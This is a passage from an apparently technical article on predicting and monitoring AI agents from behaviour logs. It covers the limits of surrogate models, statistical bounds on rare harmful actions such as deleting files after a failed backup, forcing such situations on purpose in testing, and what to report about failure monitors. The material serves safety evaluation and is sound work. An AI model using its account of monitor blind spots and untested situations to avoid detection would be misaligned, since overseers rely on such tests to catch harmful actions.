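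Blind-spot mass has an important gap, because a pair that never occurred adds nothing to it, however dangerous the action. The chance that the next step will be a new pair can be roughly estimated as the share of steps whose pair occurred exactly once. Cho and colleagues' method usually deletes these transitions, so a modeller should count them before applying it.

Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated an agent that takes the most common next action in each state. The agent handed a step to a person if the state had fewer than 50 observations, the next step was too uncertain, or too much money was at stake. At one setting, 42.3% of new cases never needed a person, but only 16.1% finished without a person and matched the log at every action. High accuracy per step can therefore still mean a low completion rate. Based on multiplying the step probabilities, 40.4% of cases should have finished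 without an unreviewed mismatch, but 49.6% did. Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the difference to correct steps clustering in the same cases, as in the example of 20 correct answers.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

Even unlimited data from one environment may not determine what an agent does in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an agent that is easier to predict than most real ones. They make three main assumptions:

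- The agent behaves as if it has a causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff.
- Its model is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment, which they call grounding.
- The observer knows what happens after every possible decision there, including the payoff.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. With either treatment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Suppose every patient also gets a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond to A or B once their blood pressure was healthy.

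Let z be the new condition, here healthy blood pressure. If nothing else is known about the patient, the success rate of decision d once everyone has z must lie between

P(success and z | d) and P(success and z | d) + 1 − P(z | d)

Treatment A's possible success rate ranges from 20% to 80%, and treatment B's from 40% to 100%. An observer can rule out a decision only if its highest possible success rate is below another decision's lowest. Here the ranges overlap, so an AI that is right about everything on record could still prefer either treatment. If 95% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, each range would be only 5 points wide, and the observer would be much more likely to be able to rule out one of the treatments.

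Bellot and colleagues also show that data from several environments can narrow these ranges. But if the agent knows only that something about certain variables has changed, not how, its behaviour in the original environment can't rule out any decision.

Real agents may choose at random or misjudge the effects of their actions. Allowing for these possibilities can only add to the set of agents that fit the records, so it can't make prediction easier. Fitting a surrogate to the same records adds no evidence about the new environment. A safety claim about that environment needs tests of the agent there or evidence about how it makes decisions.

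### Behaviour too rare to appear

The calculation for random tests also applies to harmful behaviour. If n independent runs contain no example of it, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 300 incidents in 100,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

Repeated tasks weaken the evidence further. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the harmful action depends entirely on the task, the runs provide only 50 independent observations. Up to 5.8% of tasks could then trigger the action.

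A surrogate can give a probability for a sequence that never occurred, but only by assuming that the steps in the sequence combine as they usually do. Suppose a backup fails in 2% of runs, and the agent deletes the old files in 5% of runs. If the surrogate uses the same state for successful and failed backups, so that deletion is equally likely after either, it predicts that a failed backup will be followed by a deletion in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of all runs. The true rate could be zero if the agent checks the backup before deleting, or much higher if a failure prompts it to clean up.

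Creating the rare situation on purpose takes far fewer runs. If a tester forces the backup to fail in 300 runs and the agent never deletes the files, the deletion rate after a failure is below about 1%. If the backup fails in 2% of ordinary runs, the overall deletion rate is below about 0.02%. Supporting the same claim with ordinary runs alone would take about 15,000 runs without a deletion. The forced failures have to look real to the agent, and the 2% estimate needs its own margin of error.

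### Changes of model, prompt or tools

All of these results apply to one version of the agent. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure predictor on one language model's customer-service runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, and for the worst pair it was 0.54. All four models attempted the same tasks, so the predictor may have transferred partly because it had learned which tasks are hard.

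After a change, the old surrogate can still help detect differences. The tester runs the new version on the same tasks and compares its cross-entropy under the old surrogate with the old version's. If the standard deviation of the cross-entropy between runs is 0.2 bits, about 63 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 bits. Finding no shift is weak evidence of safety, because a new prompt can change what the agent does after a rare error without affecting the average. For rare harmful actions, the count of clean runs should restart from zero unless there is a good reason to carry it over.

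### What to report about a surrogate

A report should give enough detail for a reader to check whether the evidence fits the intended use:

- The exact model version, prompts, tools, sampling settings and step limits, and whether the surrogate describes the agent's policy or the whole loop.
- The action vocabulary with examples of each label, and what happened to steps that fit no label.
- The number of runs, steps and distinct tasks, and how the modeller split them for testing.
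- The fitting method, the number of states and parameters, any smoothing, and which rare transitions the method removed.
- Cross-entropy on new tasks, next to label frequencies and a strong sequence model, with the agent's own steps scored separately.
- Results on quantities that played no part in the fitting, such as run length, loops and links between early and late steps.
- Which new inputs the tester tried, how many times, and every disagreement, including those the modeller later fixed.
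- For failure prediction, AUROC within tasks as well as overall, the share of same-task pairs, and the score of a predictor that never sees the run.
- For a monitor, results at fixed numbers of turns, the share of successful runs it would stop, and a comparison with flagging every run.
- The share of steps in thinly observed state–action pairs, with the threshold and the reason for choosing it.
- For any action that never occurred, the upper limit on its rate and the number of independent tasks behind that limit.
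- Whether anyone tested the states inside the network, and if not, a plain statement that they describe only behaviour.
- The uses the evidence supports, and the changes to the agent or its environment that would require new tests.
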